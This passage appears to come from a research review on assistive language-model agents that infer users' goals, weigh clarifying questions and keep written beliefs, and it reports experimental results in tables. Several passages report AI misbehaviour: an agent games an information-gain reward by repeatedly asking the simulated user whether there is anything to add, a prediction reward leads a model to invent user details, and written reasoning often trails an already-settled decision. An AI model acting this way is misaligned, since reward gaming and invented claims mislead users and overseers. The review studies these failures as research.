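In the gridworld, a simulated person wants to put two particular objects out of eight next to each other, which allows 28 goals. The model names two candidate pairs at each step, and a planner picks the helper's move by averaging over them. In the household simulator, the person sets a table, prepares food, or loads a fridge or dishwasher, and the model lists ten candidate goals. *MindZero* measures help by speedup:

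speedup = (steps without help) / (steps with help) − 1

If a task takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 25%. If a bad helper makes it take 125, the speedup is −20%. A helper that commits early to the wrong goal can add steps, because it fetches the wrong object and then has to change course. One that waits until it is certain of the goal saves few steps, because little work is left by then.

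| Model that names the goals | Speedup, gridworld | Speedup, household |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Small Qwen3 model | −0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Small Qwen3 model after *MindZero* training | 24.5% | 19.1% |

In the gridworld, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept changing the goals they named, so the helper turned back and forth and never picked up an object before the task ended. The comparison is a little unfair to these two models, because only the trained models were told in their prompt that the person always fetches the nearer object first. The household results come from 16 test episodes, and one of the two test apartments also appears in the list of training apartments.

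All the models in the table output goals for the same planner instead of acting directly, so the table shows the value of training the inference but not whether a written goal works better than direct action. The ablations in the household task come closer to answering that, because they compare a written distribution over goals with a single written guess. The speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the model wrote only its most likely goal, and to 5.2% when the reward lacked the term for spreading out the probabilities. Removing the prior lowered it only to 17.0%.

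*MindZero* also compares its models with AutoToM and ThoughtTracing, two methods that do explicit inference at run time by using a language model to propose and weigh hypotheses about a person's mental state. Both were too slow for the assistance tasks, so the comparison covers only questions with two possible answers, such as which object the person will pick up next. On the household questions, AutoToM answered 54.7% correctly with a small Qwen3 model. The same model trained with *MindZero* reached 72.7% with less than a tenth of the computation. AutoToM outscored that trained model when it used the stronger Gemini-3-Flash, reaching 80.2%. In the gridworld, the trained model scored 95.0% and AutoToM about 50%, though AutoToM worked from a text description of the grid instead of the image.

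Twelve students then did household tasks themselves. Before training, the small Qwen3 model sped them up by 2.6% on average and slowed them down on two of the four tasks. After training, it sped them up by 19.7%. Gemini-3-Flash sped them up by 23.4%, which was not significantly different from the trained Qwen3 model's result.

### Weighing intents before answering

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares writing out the user's possible intents with acting directly, using the same language models for both. Its assistant, REVOIR, writes several possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to candidate questions and asks only if the expected improvement in its reply exceeds the penalty for asking.

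The main alternative, ReAct, lets the model reason freely between actions without keeping a stated belief. On ambiguous questions, ReAct rarely asked for clarification and gave less correct answers. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low" made it ask even less often. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the interpretation it had already chosen. Sampling several ReAct responses and choosing the best didn't consistently help either.

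Part of REVOIR's advantage comes from how it uses the belief. An assistant that had the same written intents but kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold was nearly as accurate, but asked considerably more questions. REVOIR also adjusts when users can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a correct answer earns 1 point, and each question loses 0.1. If the first answer is final, answering at once earns 0.5 on average and asking first earns 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and a correction also loses 0.1, answering at once earns 0.95 on average. In the experiments, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could make corrections.

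The study also tested assistants that prepare meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included example users, and about 50% without them. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with examples. REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it began to cook, but the fine-tuned model had not been designed to limit its questions.

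Prompting a model to consider the user's mental state is a simpler form of explicit reasoning that can also help. *BASIS* (2026) found that it generally led to better solutions than asking for a solution directly. The models' inferences about users' beliefs improved less than their solutions, so a better answer is weak evidence that a model understands the user better.

### Imitating a Bayesian teacher

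Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. They built a small Bayesian program that keeps a belief about a hidden fact and asks whichever question should reveal the most. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, on transcripts of the program. One version learned to output only the questions and the final answer, while another learned to write out the program's belief before each action.

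In the task most like assistance, a simulated user gives hidden weights to eight film attributes. The model asks ten times which of two films the user prefers, then tries to recommend the user's favourite of 40 other films. In a word-guessing game, the model has to find a secret word from feedback on each letter. In a circuit puzzle, it queries entries of three hidden truth tables and then fills in the rest.

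| Task | Actions only | Written belief, then action | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the favourite film | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Decodes all three circuits | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |

The written belief made little difference in the circuit puzzle, where the answers to the queries are most of the solution. It made a large difference with films, where the model has to estimate eight weights from ten comparisons and apply them to 40 films. Li and colleagues traced the actions-only model's failure to this last calculation rather than to the questions it asked. Giving it the teacher's questions barely changed its success rate, but applying an exact calculation to its own questions and answers recovered much of the teacher's performance.

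The film result doesn't show that the model needs to write a belief about the user specifically. The text it writes includes a score for every candidate film, so to recommend one it only has to find the highest score. The actions-only model had to do the same work without writing anything. A control that let the actions-only model write the same amount of free reasoning would test whether a stated belief helps beyond giving the model room to calculate. The written belief also contains only the average weights, with no measure of uncertainty.

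The model's learning was specific to each task. Models trained on two of the tasks did no better on the remaining one than the original model. Like the assistant of Fern and colleagues, the teacher needs designers to specify its hypotheses in advance.

The flight study by Tsvilodub and colleagues varies the training label instead, and neither of its models writes out a belief. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. One copy of a model learned to reproduce an exact Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and another learned to predict the user's true choice. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. This measure favours the copy trained to imitate that assistant, but the labels are also a plausible cause of the gap. After one step toward red in the three-colour game, the true goal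 is another colour in one game out of five, while a Bayesian teacher always answers red. Both labels would teach the same best guess with unlimited data, but the teacher's label is less noisy when data is limited, much like the averaged rewards from AssistanceZero's search.

### Keeping the belief and discarding the history

A written belief can also replace the interaction history, which saves memory in long tasks. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) prompted models to update a written belief after each observation and then choose the next action from that text alone. This makes the model a recurrent policy whose hidden state is readable text.

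They tested it on five tasks, including Wordle, a twenty-questions game and diagnosing a customer's technical problem, with 40 games each. The models did worse than when they acted on the full history, by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all strong models in 2025. They left facts out, reasoned wrongly about new evidence or wrote down events that never happened, and each error carried over into every later belief. Models that wrote a belief and also kept the history generally did better, so the losses came mainly from discarding the evidence. Li and colleagues saw a similar error in about 2% of word games, when the model dropped the secret word from its list of candidates and then repeated one guess until the game ended.

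Lidayan and colleagues reduced the shortfall by training models with a reward for beliefs from which past observations could be reconstructed. It shrank from 21% to 8% in a collaborative coding task and disappeared in a number-guessing game, where the designers could score the belief more precisely.

Task reward alone gives a model little guidance about what to write. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to summarise a conversation for a separate assistant whose weights stayed fixed. During training, a critic that knew the user's hidden state scored each summary by how well it predicted that state. This outperformed training on task reward alone. Jeong and colleagues warn that rewarding only prediction encourages the model to invent details, such as stating that the user is a vegetarian because that fits the hidden state, even though the user never mentioned it.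 They therefore added a reward for summaries that stay tied to the conversation.

Ordinary summaries can also lose uncertainty, since they tend to record one best guess. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a model labels each statement with a word such as "confirmed", "probable" or "possible", and a separate policy acts on these statements and the latest observation.

### Learning to ask from reward

Reward can also teach a language model to ask good questions without a separate belief, as it did for small networks in gridworlds. M R and colleagues hid up to 15 details of an image description from Qwen3-8B and let it question a simulated user who answered only what it asked. The model then wrote a full description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details in that description. It learned by comparing 32 attempts at the same request.

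With one question per detail, the model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask questions, training made no real difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the improvement came from the interaction and not from better guesses. The trained model's questions were also about 20 to 35 words longer, and longer questions can draw out more than one detail. When the model could choose when to stop, the measured advantage shrank to between 6 and 17 points after adjustment for the number and length of messages. That adjustment may be too strict, because a good question gets a fuller answer.

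The model trained with a fixed number of questions, so it learned what to ask but not when to stop. When it could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. In a study with 76 people, who could end the questions at any time, the trained assistant still produced images closer to the target than the original model did, and it needed fewer questions and less time.

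This assistant is less end-to-end than it looks, because its final output is a written statement of what the user wants, and its reward depends on whether that statement matches the true answer. The reward is effectively a goal label given at the end of the conversation.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant to choose between asking a question and answering, given stated costs. Imitating the best-scoring conversations would also teach the assistant poor choices that happened to score well. The method instead looks for the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over several interpretations of the request. This averaging is another way to remove the noise that uncertainty about the goal creates.

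Rewarding an agent directly for gaining information can go wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent earned reward for learning about a simulated user's hidden goal. It soon settled on repeatedly asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The designers had to train it with a stricter simulated user.

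### Is the written belief the one the model acts on?

In some designs, the assistant must rely on its written beliefs. *MindZero*'s planner and the acting step in *ABBEL* receive no other account of the past, so changing the text would change the information they act on. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model still receives the whole conversation when it acts. Its recommendation was almost always the film with the highest written score, but this would also happen if the same hidden calculation produced both the scores and the recommendation.

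Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the model's internal beliefs by changing them. They averaged its hidden states over 500 conversations that strongly implied a preference, such as for cheap flights, and mixed this average into the model's activity in a new conversation. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief should have changed it and stayed the same otherwise. A model unaffected by the edit would score about 0.5.

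| Measure | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement when an exact calculation uses the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Response to an edit with the model's own belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Response to an edit with the other model's belief | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The model trained on Bayesian recommendations largely acted on its belief, while the one trained on true choices barely responded to its own. The second row shows that the model trained on true choices held useful information about the user but did not act on it. Editing the belief had an effect only when the edit covered many tokens and eight layers at once. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it there had no effect.

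A language model's written reasoning may follow a decision as well as shape it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that moves through a small maze to collect a key and open a door. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The chosen move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning also explicitly committed to a move, the choice had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. In a few cases, the model had walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its path.

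When Okcu and colleagues inserted written reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced choice still followed the inserted text. Editing the hidden states gave them much less control. The maze is fully visible and involves no user, so these results concern beliefs about position and may not carry over to beliefs about a person's goal.

A similar edit could test an assistant's written belief. Suppose the human in the three-colour game has stepped twice toward red, and the model has written a probability of 0.97 for red. Researchers could change the text to give blue 0.97, leave the record of the steps alone, and let the model continue. If it then collects blue, it is acting on the written belief, and if it collects red, it is working from the record. If the written uncertainty also matters, changing the text to 0.47 for red and 0.47 for blue should make the model wait. Rewording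 the belief without changing any probability should have no effect. The results could differ between tasks, since a written belief is easier to ignore for a model that decodes circuits equally well without one than for a model that has to compare 40 films.
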